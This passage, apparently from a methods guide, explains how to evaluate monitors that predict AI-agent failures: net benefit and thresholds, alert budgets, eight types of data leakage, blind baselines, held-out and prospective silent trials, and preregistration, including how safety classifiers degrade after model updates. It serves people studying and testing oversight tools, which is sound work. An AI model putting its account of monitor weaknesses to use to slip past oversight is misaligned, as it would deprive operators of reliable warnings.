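Whether it is good enough for 30% of alarms to be real depends on how much harm a missed failure and a false alarm each do. Net benefit puts both harms on one scale. To calculate it, the operator first chooses a decision threshold *t*, the lowest probability of failure at which intervening is worthwhile.

Van Calster and colleagues explain this choice in terms of odds. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each real one. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, that means up to nine women with benign tumours having advanced surgery for each woman with a malignant one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% (19 false alarms per real one) to 40% (three per two real ones). For *n* cases:

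net benefit = [real alarms − false alarms × *t*/(1 − *t*)] / *n*

Suppose the invented author's operator chooses a threshold of 10%, and the monitor flags the same 272 sessions as before, with 82 caught failures and 190 false alarms. Each false alarm then cancels a ninth of the benefit of catching a failure, so the result is as good as catching 82 − 190/9, or about 61, failures with no false alarms. Dividing by 2,000 sessions gives a net benefit of 0.030. Never intervening scores 0, and intervening in every session scores (100 − 1,900/9)/2,000, or about −0.056, so the monitor is much better than either policy.

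A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, because operators may disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed failures. The version of the author's score with only three predictions (70%, 14% and 2%) is simple enough to work out by hand. The table gives its total net benefit over 2,000 sessions, measured as the number of failures caught minus a penalty for false alarms.

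| Decision threshold | False alarms accepted per real one | Using the monitor | Intervening in every session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| 5% | 19 | 81.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 61.1 | −111 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 33.3 | −1,167 |

At a threshold of 1%, the monitor flags every session because its lowest prediction is 2%, so it adds nothing. None of the 1,550 sessions with that prediction failed. If the monitor had predicted 0% for them, the total would have been 96.5. This miscalibration barely affected the Brier score, but it would lower this operator's total by the equivalent of about 16 caught failures.

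Net benefit also depends on the base rate. In 100,000 sessions with a base rate of 0.1%, the original threshold gives 82 real alarms and 9,990 false ones. If one real alarm offsets nine false ones, the net benefit is 82 − 9,990/9, or −1,028, so the operator would be better off without the monitor. If the author first corrects the predictions for the new base rate and flags only sessions with a corrected risk of at least 10%, the monitor catches about 15 of the 100 failures with about 60 false alarms, and the net benefit rises to about 8. This assumes that the most extreme scores still follow the bell curves, which the author could hardly check with so few failures.

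Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing a threshold by a purely statistical rule, such as maximising sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. That rule implicitly sets the threshold at the base rate. With a base rate of 0.1%, it would mean accepting 999 false alarms for each real one, regardless of the consequences of a false alarm.

Developers sometimes want a very low threshold. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards switched some requests to a less capable model, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. The launch version blocked almost all biology queries because misuse could be catastrophic, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*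 (Anthropic, 2026).

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut these switches by about 85%. A decision curve can justify many false alarms when a miss is bad enough, but a better classifier can often avoid them. Net benefit also assumes that intervening helps when the alarm is correct. This assumption needs separate testing for AI agents, because interventions triggered by accurate predictions have made some agents perform worse.

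### Loopzero and a fixed alert budget

An operator may also start from the number of alarms that people have time to check. If each alarm takes ten minutes, the 272 in the invented example take about 45 hours. An alert budget sets the maximum number of alarms in advance, and the author then reports how many failures the monitor catches within it. This prevents a monitor from looking more sensitive just because it raises more alarms.

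Mullett, an independent researcher, used a false-alarm budget in Loopzero, a framework for testing warnings of "recursive collapse", in which a system driven partly by its own output keeps running while it gets worse. He proposed three warning signs: the system amplifies disturbances more, its recent states persist for longer, and its behaviour becomes less varied. Before the evaluation, he set the acceptable false-positive rate at 0.03 to 0.07, or roughly one false alarm per 20 controls (cases without a collapse).

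He tested the detectors on two datasets. The first had 38 control units and 16 event units, each covering up to two hours of US market trading. For the second, he replayed film ratings from 40,339 people through a simple recommender system. In 35,584 cases the recommender failed to recover films the person had liked, which he counted as a collapse. The other 4,755 cases were controls.

No detector was accepted on either dataset. Mullett's own detector raised no alarms. It would have raised one only if two signals were above the 95th percentile of the controls and the third was below the 5th, for three windows in a row. If the three signals were independent, only one control window in 8,000 would meet all three thresholds, so the rule was probably much too strict.

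On the market data, the standard method that came closest flagged 5 of the 38 controls and 1 of the 16 events. On the recommender data, the closest standard method flagged 1.4% of the controls and 11% of the events, so its false-positive rate was below the band.

When Mullett cut the market data into one-hour segments, one standard method had a false-positive rate of 0.08, outside the band he had fixed in advance. If he had been free to widen the band to 0.02–0.08 afterwards, he could have reported an accepted detector. He also excluded settings that never raised an alarm, which would otherwise have looked good on false positives, and he prominently reported his own detector's failure. He founded a company that has applied for a patent on related monitoring methods, and he discloses this commercial interest.

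The market test is too small to support a strong conclusion. With 38 controls, the false-positive rate falls inside the band only if there are exactly two false alarms, since one is 2.6% and three are 7.9%. Even if the segments were independent, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 5% would produce exactly two false alarms only about 28% of the time. But all 16 event segments come from two market crises and the controls come from five calmer episodes, so the segments are not independent. Mullett acknowledges this and treats the recommender data as the decisive test.

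There, 88% of the units are events. The band doesn't depend on that share, which is a strength of the design, but predictive values do. The closest standard method raised about 3,938 real alarms and 65 false ones, so 98% of its alarms were real. It flagged events at about eight times the rate it flagged controls, almost the same ratio as the invented author's monitor. At a base rate of 5%, about 30% of its alarms would be real, and at 0.1%, about 0.8% would be. Even a detector with perfect sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would be right only about once in 50 alarms at a base rate of 0.1%, so the band allows many false alarms when failures are rare.

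A detector might still work despite the "No detector accepted" result, because a method can miss the band if none of its preset thresholds gives a false-positive rate inside it. Axelsson points out that choosing at random between two settings of a detector can give any false-positive rate between theirs, so a method with one setting below the band and another above it could always reach it. Reaching the band wouldn't prove much either, because flagging 5% of the recommender units at random would almost certainly satisfy it. A stronger contract would also require a minimum sensitivity.

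In an exploratory analysis, Mullett loosened his detector's thresholds to the median of the controls. On the recommender data it then flagged 7.5% of the events and 0.23% of the controls, which suggests some useful signal. On the market data it flagged 3 of 16 events and 9 of 38 controls, a slightly higher rate for the controls than for the events.

The three warning signs pointed in the predicted direction on the recommender data, but the differences were small, equivalent to AUCs of about 0.52 to 0.55 if the signals are normally distributed. All three held at the planned replay length of 50 steps, but one reversed at 40 steps and two were indistinguishable from zero at 60. Mullett has not yet run the comparisons with random and popularity-based recommenders, which he considers necessary to attribute the pattern to recursive feedback.

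## Data leakage and how to check for it

A risk score can have an excellent AUC, Brier score and ECE on held-out data and still fail in use if the model or its test contains information that an operator would not have when making the prediction. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. This relationship doesn't hold in the cases the performance claim is about, so leakage usually makes a model look better than it is.

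### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. The table gives an example of each from an agent's telemetry.

| Type | Example in telemetry |
|---|---|
| No test set | The author tunes the score on all 2,000 sessions and computes the AUC on the same sessions. |
| Preprocessing on all the data | The author fills in missing response times with an average that includes the test sessions. |
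| Feature selection on all the data | The author keeps the ten signals that best separate failures in the whole log, then splits it. |
| Duplicates | The log contains the same session twice, and the copies land on opposite sides of the split. |
| Illegitimate features | The model uses a field that staff fill in only after a failure, such as an incident number. |
| Temporal leakage | The model trains on June's sessions and "predicts" May's. |
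| Dependent cases | Sessions from the same run, user or task are in both the training set and the test set. |
| Unrepresentative test set | The author leaves out sessions with an unclear outcome, then claims to predict all failures. |

Preparing the data before splitting it can leak a great deal of test data into the training set. When failures are rare, authors often copy them to balance the dataset. Suppose an author has 100 failed sessions and 1,900 healthy ones. If he adds 18 copies of each failed session and then holds out a random 30% of the data for testing, almost every failed session in the test set will have an identical copy in the training set. He could avoid this by splitting first and copying only the failures in the training set.

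Data preparation can leak information from the test period even if it doesn't use the labels. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, tested six detectors on logs from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer. One of the detectors represents each log message by its words. Its average precision was 0.68 when they built this representation only from message types known before the test period, and 0.80 when they also included types that first appeared later. They report the higher figure separately. An operator couldn't match it, because that would require knowing message types that haven't appeared yet.

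Near-duplicates are easy to create by accident. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes the problem in data for diagnosing machine faults. If each time window starts one step after the last, neighbouring windows share all but one step, and a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets.

Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. An incident number is just as useless for predicting failures, because it doesn't exist until someone has noticed the failure and opened an incident.

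The claim also determines whether dependent cases are a problem. Having the same users on both sides of the split is a fair test if the operator will only monitor users already in the log, but not if the monitor has to work for new users. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026), a study of how long jobs take on shared computers, warns that scores on random splits benefit from repeated users, groups and applications. When tested on a later period, its best model explained only 24% of the variation in running time.

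Earlier researchers did not count an unrepresentative test set as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like other forms of leakage, it creates a spurious link between inputs and outcome and inflates the results. They cite a study that left out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of errors in research that uses machine learning, covering 17 fields. Together, the reviews found problems in 294 papers, and leakage came up in every review. Their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields when it was last updated in May 2024.

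These totals don't measure what share of all papers have leaks, because the list contains only reviews that found errors. The share varies widely between reviews: 11 of 58 papers in software engineering, 22 of 30 in computer security and 156 of 171 in law. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. They also stress that such an error doesn't prove a claim false or an author careless, and Narayanan has made several himself.

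They looked more closely at the prediction of civil wars, where several researchers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. They found 12 papers that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leaks, and these were the only four that claimed that complex models performed better. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

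Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood's paper and Yu Wang's paper each incorrectly reused a dataset with values already filled in. Kaufman and colleagues used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, their AUC advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

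The leaks had affected the simple models too, but the complex ones fitted the spurious patterns more easily. Comparing a framework with a simple baseline on the same cases therefore doesn't correct for leakage, because a leak may raise the more flexible model's scores more.

According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by checking the code and rerunning the analyses, which they could do only because the authors had shared all their code and data. A framework published without code or data may contain the same errors, and a careful description of its methods is weak evidence that it doesn't.

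### Recognising the run instead of the failure

Suppose the invented author trains a model on a random 70% of his 2,000 sessions and tests it on the rest. Suppose also that the eight bad runs were long, with 41 sessions each, for a total of 328 sessions, of which 100 failed and 228 did not. Each bad run then has about 29 sessions in the training set and 12 in the test set.

Even if the author removes the run's ID, telemetry usually contains something else that identifies the run, such as the machine's name, the software version, the start time or the memory in use. The model can use these details in the training sessions to learn which eight runs are associated with failures. It can then give every test session from those runs the same high score and every other session a low one.

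Each failed session now outranks every session from the good runs and ties with the healthy sessions from the bad runs. Of the 1,900 healthy sessions, 1,672 come from good runs and 228 from bad ones. A tie counts as half, so with the same proportions in the test set:

AUC = (1,672 + 228/2) / 1,900 = 0.94

This matches the author's headline figure exactly, even though the model can't distinguish a failed session from a healthy one in the same run. If it predicts a 30% risk for sessions in the bad runs and 0% for the rest, its Brier score is 0.035, close to the author's 0.030, and its ECE is almost zero. The next bad run will have a new fingerprint, so the model won't warn of it.

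If the author holds out whole runs, the fingerprints from training no longer help, and this model's AUC drops to 0.5. A model that had also learned something about failure itself would still score above 0.5. But the estimate would be rough, because a held-out 30% of the runs would include only two or three bad ones. Blair and Sambanis, in one of the civil-war studies without a detected leak, reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data with 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC.

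Gurov (2026), an independent researcher, reports a leak of this kind in his own work in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*. He studied how long lines of code survive in 120 software projects. An early model predicted which new lines would disappear within ninety days, with an AUC of 0.92. He didn't believe the result because nothing in his other analyses could explain such a high AUC.

He had split the lines of code by file. Lines added in the same commit (a set of changes saved together) tend to have similar lifetimes, and this split often put them in both the training and test sets. To measure the effect, he changed only the split. Concordance, which resembles AUC but compares predicted risks with lifetimes, was 0.83 when he split by file, about 0.75 when he split by commit, and 0.72 when he trained on the past and tested on the following half-year.

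The model used only information available when the programmer wrote the line, so checking when each feature became available would not have revealed the leak. Gurov at first wrongly blamed lines that programmers had deleted together, but keeping those lines on the same side of the split lowered the concordance only to 0.77.

### Leakage in predicting system failures

The closest established research to AI failure prediction uses telemetry to predict failures in ordinary computer systems. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions*, repeated earlier studies on two public datasets. One records about 670,000 jobs on a Google computing cluster over 29 days, and the task is to predict from a job's first five minutes whether it will fail. The other contains a year of daily readings from hard disks at the storage company Backblaze, and the task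 is to predict errors one week ahead.

With a random split, the average AUC was 0.98 for the Google jobs and 0.99 for the disks. When Lyu and colleagues trained on earlier data and tested on later data, the averages fell to 0.94 and 0.91. For the disks, this means the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from about 1% to 9%.

A lower AUC on later data could also mean that the system had changed. The monthly failure rate for the disks did fall from 0.19% to 0.02% over the year. To separate this explanation from leakage, Lyu and colleagues retrained a model before each test prediction, using all the data available up to that point. A model trained on less data shouldn't score higher than this in a test without leakage. Models tested on a random split generally did, which is good evidence that the split leaked information about the future.

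They also imitated deployment by developing models on the first half of each dataset and applying them to the second half. For one neural network on the Google data, a random split within the first half overestimated the later AUC by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.004 for a split by time.

Studies of log anomaly detection, which looks for abnormal sequences of log messages, have given similar warnings for years. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) found that models generally performed better when trained on randomly chosen logs than on the earliest ones. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) found that splitting the data by time made most models less effective, both on a company's own logs and on the public HDFS dataset.

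Xiao and colleagues show why HDFS is such an easy test. Its 575,061 sessions from a distributed file system contain only 589 distinct combinations of event counts. With a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions share a combination with a training session, and all six detectors had an average precision of at least 0.98. Keeping sessions with the same combination on the same side of the split lowered average precision to between 0.62 and 0.87. On the supercomputer logs, splitting by time lowered it from at least 0.92 to between 0.21 and 0.68.

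The ranking of the detectors also changed. A simple logistic regression on event counts ranked fifth of six on HDFS with the random split and first with the grouped split. A more elaborate detector fell from joint first to last on HDFS, but ranked first on the later supercomputer logs. An author who chooses a method by its score on a random split may therefore choose the wrong one.

The grouped HDFS test is probably harsher than real use, since a working file system would keep producing familiar patterns. Its results also varied a lot with which groups were in the test set, so the new ranking is uncertain. But an operator who wants warning of unfamiliar failures should give the grouped figures more weight than the nearly perfect ones.

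### Blind baselines

A blind baseline is a predictor without access to the signal being tested. If it does as well as the full method, the test can't show that the signal is useful. The best-known examples come from research on membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in a language model's training data.

To test a membership inference attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data and texts that weren't. They often took the first group from before the model's training cutoff and the second from after it. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate the two groups without using the language model. On all eight datasets they examined, their blind methods beat the best published attacks, though sometimes only narrowly.

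WikiMIA, for example, compares Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages from 2023 onwards. At a 5% false positive rate, the best published attack identified 43% of the training texts, checking the dates mentioned in the text identified 52%, and a simple classifier based on word counts identified 95%.

Matching the two groups more carefully often didn't help. Another dataset used old books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, with similar publication dates in both groups. But the library had changed the format of the preface it adds to each book, so the format helped reveal which group a book was in. The blind method identified 55% of the training books at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 19% for the attack.

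Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found the same problem independently. Their word-count classifier had an AUC of up to 0.99 on datasets assembled after a model's release, but close to 0.5 on data the developers had split at random before training.

In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) then built a fairer test by taking a model saved partway through training and comparing texts it had already processed with texts due later in the same shuffled sequence. Blind baselines had an AUC of about 0.50, as they should. Six published attacks, tested on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, also scored about 0.50, and none scored significantly higher.

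Membership inference can still succeed. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports a successful attack that takes much more compute, though its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. A strong blind baseline therefore means that the test provides no evidence that a method has signal, though the method may still have some.

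Taking failures from incident reports and healthy sessions from routine logs can cause data leakage, because the two sources may differ in date, format or level of detail. For agent monitors, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* used a predictor that sees only the task as a blind baseline.

### Checks an outsider can run

Most of these checks require the author's data and code.

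| Check | Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| List when each feature becomes known | A value is final only after the moment of prediction | The model uses information it won't have in operation |
| Search for duplicates and near-duplicates across the split | Many test sessions have a match in the training set | The AUC may partly reflect memorised cases |
| Split by run, then by time | The AUC falls well below its value with a random split | The model recognises runs, uses future information or doesn't cope with change |
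| Drop the strongest feature | The AUC collapses | The claim depends on one feature, whose origin needs investigating |
| Shuffle the labels and rerun everything | The average AUC stays above 0.5 | The procedure passes test outcomes to the model |
| Train a predictor on timestamps or metadata alone | Its AUC is close to the full model's | The test can't show that the other signals add anything |

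The feature list should show when each value becomes final. For example, "errors so far" is available during a session, while "errors in the session" is available only at the end. This is the only check a reader can attempt from a written description, if the author defines the features precisely enough.

Duplicates may just reflect how a system behaves, as they do in HDFS. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting the share of test patterns that also occur in training. A reader with the data can also compute the AUC separately for test sessions without a match in training. Deleting duplicates carelessly can introduce a new bias. Meeus and colleagues examined a benchmark whose builders had removed texts that overlapped too much with the training data, but from only one of the two groups. On computer code, strict removal raised the word-count classifier's AUC from 0.51 to 0.86, because the remaining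 texts were unusual.

If the AUC falls between the random split and the split by run, this suggests that the sessions are dependent. If it falls further with the split by time, the cause may be future information or real change in the system. Retraining on all the past data, as Lyu and colleagues did, can help tell these apart.

If the AUC collapses when the strongest feature is removed, that feature deserves a closer look, but the collapse doesn't prove leakage, since a legitimate signal can be that important. Leakage is also possible when the AUC hardly changes, because several features may carry the same improper information. It also helps to check what the strongest feature measures. In an early version of Gurov's study, it was the variety of characters in a line, which an outside reader pointed out was mostly a measure of the line's length.

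The reader should shuffle the labels before every other step, including feature selection, and average the AUC over many shuffles. A single shuffle isn't enough because a test set of 600 sessions with 30 failures will often give an AUC anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61 by chance.

To check whether a model is recognising runs, the reader can pick eight of the 160 runs at random, treat them as the bad ones and assign the failures to their sessions. These labels have nothing to do with what went wrong, so if the average AUC is still high with a random split of sessions, the model is recognising runs. Ordinary shuffling won't reveal this, because it scatters the failures across all 160 runs.

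For the metadata check, suppose all eight bad runs took place in the same two weeks, along with 300 of the 1,900 healthy sessions. A predictor that flags only the sessions in those weeks has an AUC of (1,600 + 300/2)/1,900, or 0.92. The author's 0.94 would then be hardly better than using the date alone. A faulty update might have caused the failures, so the dates could help identify past failures, but they wouldn't help predict the next one.

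If an author won't share data, a reader can ask for the "model info sheet" that Kapoor and Narayanan propose. Its 21 questions require authors to argue that they kept training and test data apart, that each feature is legitimate, and that the test set represents the cases the claim covers. Kapoor and Narayanan judge that the sheets would have exposed the leaks in all four civil-war papers. They acknowledge that an author can fill one in wrongly and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

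### Leaks that pass the checks

A framework can pass all six checks and still have a misleading AUC. If the author derived the labels from the score, no way of splitting the data removes the circularity. Readers also can't tell from the checks how many scores the author tried on the test data before choosing one.

Splitting by run works only if the runs are independent. Two runs on different machines may both fail because they depend on the same outside service, and the log may not record that they share it. Kapoor and Narayanan call dependence a hard problem in general, because researchers often don't know which cases are connected. A metadata predictor that scores 0.5 also gives only limited reassurance. Meeus and colleagues point out that a more capable classifier might find differences that a simple one misses.

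An outsider who receives a finished table instead of raw logs can't see how the author prepared it. If the author used the outcomes to fill in missing values, those values will look like ordinary measurements. Missing sessions are just as hard to detect. If the worst crashes also destroyed their logs, the test set will contain only the milder failures, however the data is split.

Leakage can also occur when a monitor built on a language model is tested on public benchmarks, because the model's training data may include the tasks or their solutions. Researchers have used membership inference attacks to look for this contamination, but those that need little compute do no better than chance in a fair test. An outsider therefore usually has to rely on the developer's account of the training data or use tasks written after the model's training ended.

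## Held-out tests, from random splits to prospective trials

A score can have a high AUC for several reasons other than predicting failures. The table lists six tests an author can run, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resubstitution: testing on the cases used to build the score | Only a score that fails even on its own data | Overfitting |
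| Cross-validation with random sessions | Overfitting to individual sessions | Recognising runs |
| Split by run | Recognising runs | Future information and change over time |
| Split by time | Using later sessions to predict earlier ones | Other systems, and choices made after seeing the later data |
| Different system, same score | Dependence on one system's quirks | Choices made after seeing the results |
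| Prospective silent trial | Tuning to the outcomes, and alarms that change them | Other systems, and whether acting on alarms reduces harm |

Cross-validation and splits by run are internal validation. Tests on a later period or another system count as external validation if the author leaves the score unchanged.

### Testing on the development data

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call the result of resubstitution "apparent performance" and show how misleading it can be. Using data on 20,207 injured patients, 3,089 of whom died, they predicted death from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten noise variables. A model built on all the patients had an AUC of 0.815, but models built on small samples had apparent AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1. Even the smallest samples, of 200 patients, included about 30 deaths,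 while the invented author has only eight bad runs.

Cross-validation tests a score on cases that weren't used to build it. The author divides the data into groups, usually five or ten, builds the score on all but one and tests it on the group left out. The author repeats this until each group has been tested once, then averages the results. Collins and colleagues prefer this to a single random split, which leaves less data for building the score and little for testing it. Authors who use a single split may also be tempted to redo it until they like the result.

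### How tuning uses up a test set

Each time an author changes a score after seeing a test result, the score fits the test cases a little more closely, and after enough changes the test set serves as more development data.

Suppose the invented author tries 50 unrelated, useless scores on his 8 bad runs and 152 good ones. Each has a true AUC of 0.5, but chance will push some higher. The AUC equals the Mann-Whitney *U* statistic divided by the number of pairs, as Van Calster and colleagues note. *U* is the number of pairs in which the failure has the higher score. For a useless score with *F* failures and *N* non-failures, the variance of *U* is *FN*(*F* + *N* + 1)/12. Dividing by (*FN*)² and taking the square root gives the standard error of the AUC:

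SE = √[(*F* + *N* + 1)/(12*FN*)] = √[161/(12 × 8 × 152)] ≈ 0.105

The highest of 50 independent values from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The best of the 50 useless scores will therefore have an average AUC of about 0.5 + 2.25 × 0.105, or 0.74. The chance that at least one exceeds 0.70 is roughly three in four. If the author also chooses each score's direction after seeing the labels, the best AUC will average about 0.76.

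He could easily mistake this for a strong result. If he treats his 2,000 sessions as independent, the standard error appears to be only 0.03, and he would expect the best of 50 useless scores to reach an AUC of just 0.57.

The best of 50 useless scores would almost never reach an AUC of 0.94. But choosing the best of many scores also inflates the AUC of a score with some merit, and fitting weights to dozens of signals means searching far more than 50 combinations.

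How an author frames the problem can matter as much as the formula. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts are. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. An author who tried both could publish the first as a success and omit the second.

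### Nested cross-validation and bootstrap correction

Nested cross-validation tests the whole procedure, including the choice of formula. The invented author could divide his runs into eight groups of 20, each with one bad run. He would set one group aside, use ordinary cross-validation on the other 140 runs to choose among the 50 formulas, and test the winner on the group he set aside. He would then repeat this for each of the other groups.

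He may select different formulas in different rounds, so the result measures how well his whole procedure works, including the selection. If all 50 formulas are useless, the AUC will average about 0.5 instead of 0.74. For the final score, he applies the same procedure to all 160 runs.

Bootstrap correction estimates how much overfitting has inflated the AUC and subtracts it. The steps below follow Collins and colleagues, with invented figures and with runs in place of patients:

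1. Build the score on all 160 runs and compute its AUC on them, for example 0.94.
2. Draw 160 runs at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat every step of building the score on this sample, including the choice of formula.
4. Compute the new score's AUC on the sample, for example 0.96, and on the original runs, for example 0.89. The difference of 0.07 is the optimism.
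5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times and subtract the average optimism from the first AUC. If the average is 0.07, the corrected AUC is 0.87.

The correction will be too small if the author skips part of step 3, for instance by refitting only the formula already chosen. It can also be too small for a score that memorises runs, because each sample contains about 63% of the original runs. With only eight bad runs, a typical sample includes five different ones.

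Collins and colleagues generally advise against setting aside a test set when building a model, because resampling makes better use of the data. Hofman and colleagues describe a test set that the researcher uses only once as standard practice. Unlike resampling, a single-use test set also guards against choices that a program can't repeat, such as an idea the researcher had while looking at a plot. But the invented author has too few bad runs to set any aside, so he would do better to resample his existing logs and use future runs as his single-use test set.

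### Testing on later periods

Collins and colleagues also advise against splitting by time during development, because a score built only on older data may be out of date. They prefer internal-external cross-validation, which holds out one hospital, region or other natural group at a time. Researchers used this method to test a model of deterioration in covid-19 patients on 74,944 people from nine UK regions. Its AUC in the held-out regions ranged from 0.75 to 0.77. The developer of an agent monitor could hold out one customer or type of task at a time.

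Time splits are more useful for telemetry, where Lyu and colleagues found that random splits leaked information about the future. An author can use a time split to estimate how well the score will perform on later sessions, then rebuild the score on all the data before using it.

Several cutoff dates are better than one, because any one test period may be unusually easy or hard. Gurov used five cutoffs, six months apart, each time training on everything before the cutoff and testing on the next half-year. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025), a study of models that predict problems in computer systems, divides three years of hard-disk data into months. It trains on the first half and tests on the remaining months in order, which can also show whether a model gets worse with age.

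### Other systems and model versions

A score that works on later data from one system may fail on another. Dubey's monitor did little better than chance on an agent built on a different language model until he recalibrated it.

The framework in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* refits the link between score and failure for each domain because the link can change direction. Its AUC of 0.637 comes from 5,000 coding-agent runs in SWE-smith, with an unsolved task counted as a failure. The basic score had an AUC of only 0.548, although the paper says calibrating the full model meant fitting just the two constants of its S-shaped curve. Such a curve can't raise an AUC that is already above 0.5, so the two versions must differ in some other way.

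The evidence for the change of direction comes from a brief "smoke test" on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks where agents can fail by doing too little. The paper reports no figures for this test, so it is only a plausible warning. Refitting the curve also requires labelled failures from the new setting.

A score can also stop working when a developer updates the underlying model. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated such updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They studied safety classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They used two Qwen models to compute embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They then trained a simple classifier on 70% of the comments, froze it, and altered the embeddings of the test comments.

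Random noise of 0.02 cut the AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, while noise below 0.01 had little effect. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, although its ECE eventually rose from 1.2% to 22.6%. An operator who watched only average confidence might have missed the failure.

The drift was probably much larger than the paper suggests. The paper equates noise of 0.02 with turning an embedding by about 1 degree. But its formula adds noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. Adding this to an embedding of length 1 turns it by about 31 degrees.

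Sahoo and colleagues also report that the AUC collapsed when they shifted all the embeddings by the same amount in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because such a shift should change all the classifier's scores almost equally and leave the AUC nearly unchanged.

They didn't test a real model update, and they list the size of real drift as unknown. Dubey's test with two real models is better evidence that scores don't carry over between models. Still, their advice to treat a classifier as specific to one model version is sensible. The invented author should name the model version his agent uses and retest the score on labelled sessions after each update.

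### The prospective silent trial

In a prospective silent trial, the author freezes the score, runs it on live sessions and stores each value before anyone knows the outcome. Nobody sees the values or acts on them. Later, someone who hasn't seen the scores labels the sessions, and the author computes the metrics once.

As with the sepsis models that ran silently, nobody acts on the alarms, so they can't change the recorded outcomes. The score also can't use information from after the prediction, and the author can't tune it to outcomes that haven't happened. The operator's usual safeguards should stay on, because a silent trial lets some flagged sessions fail.

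To find out whether the alarms reduce harm, the author would need to run another trial, showing the alarms in a random half of the runs, hiding them in the rest and comparing the harm in the two groups.

### Preregistration

A silent trial still leaves room for choices after the results are in, such as dropping awkward sessions or switching metrics. Preregistration makes such changes visible, because the author publishes or deposits a dated plan before the test. For the invented author, the steps would be:

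1. **Formula.** Record the exact code, weights, telemetry inputs and model version.
2. **Threshold.** State when the score raises an alarm, for example at a predicted risk of 10%.
3. **Label.** Define a failure and when it begins, and name who will label the sessions.
4. **Exclusions.** List the sessions that won't count, such as automatic health checks, and say how to treat missing logs.
5. **Primary metric.** Choose one, for example the AUC across sessions, with a margin of error from resampling whole runs. Also set the date or number of runs at which the trial ends.
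6. **Success criterion.** For example, the 95% interval must lie entirely above 0.80, and the AUC must beat that of a simple count of error messages.
7. **Time stamp.** Submit the plan to a registry such as OSF or AsPredicted, which records the date.

If the author is still building the score, Hofman and colleagues suggest registering in two stages. Before training, researchers record the question, outcome, inputs, metrics and baselines. Before testing, they record the finished model, any changes to the plan and whether they have already looked at the test data.

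Six doctoral students tried this on a survey of teenagers. One had registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean and later decided another method was better, but kept to the plan. When Hofman and colleagues asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result if they didn't report doing so. Six people are too few to estimate how common this is, but their answers show that researchers can fill in the form without understanding its purpose.

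Preregistration is weaker for existing logs, because a reader can't verify that the author hadn't already studied the outcomes. Hofman and colleagues gave the students training data with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could look for missing values and odd distributions without seeing which inputs went with which outcomes. A colleague could shuffle the outcomes in an author's logs in the same way.

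Preregistration is different from hashing files after the results are known. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if a single character does. If an author publishes hashes with the results, readers can check that the files haven't changed since, but not whether the author tried 50 formulas or rewrote the labels beforehand.

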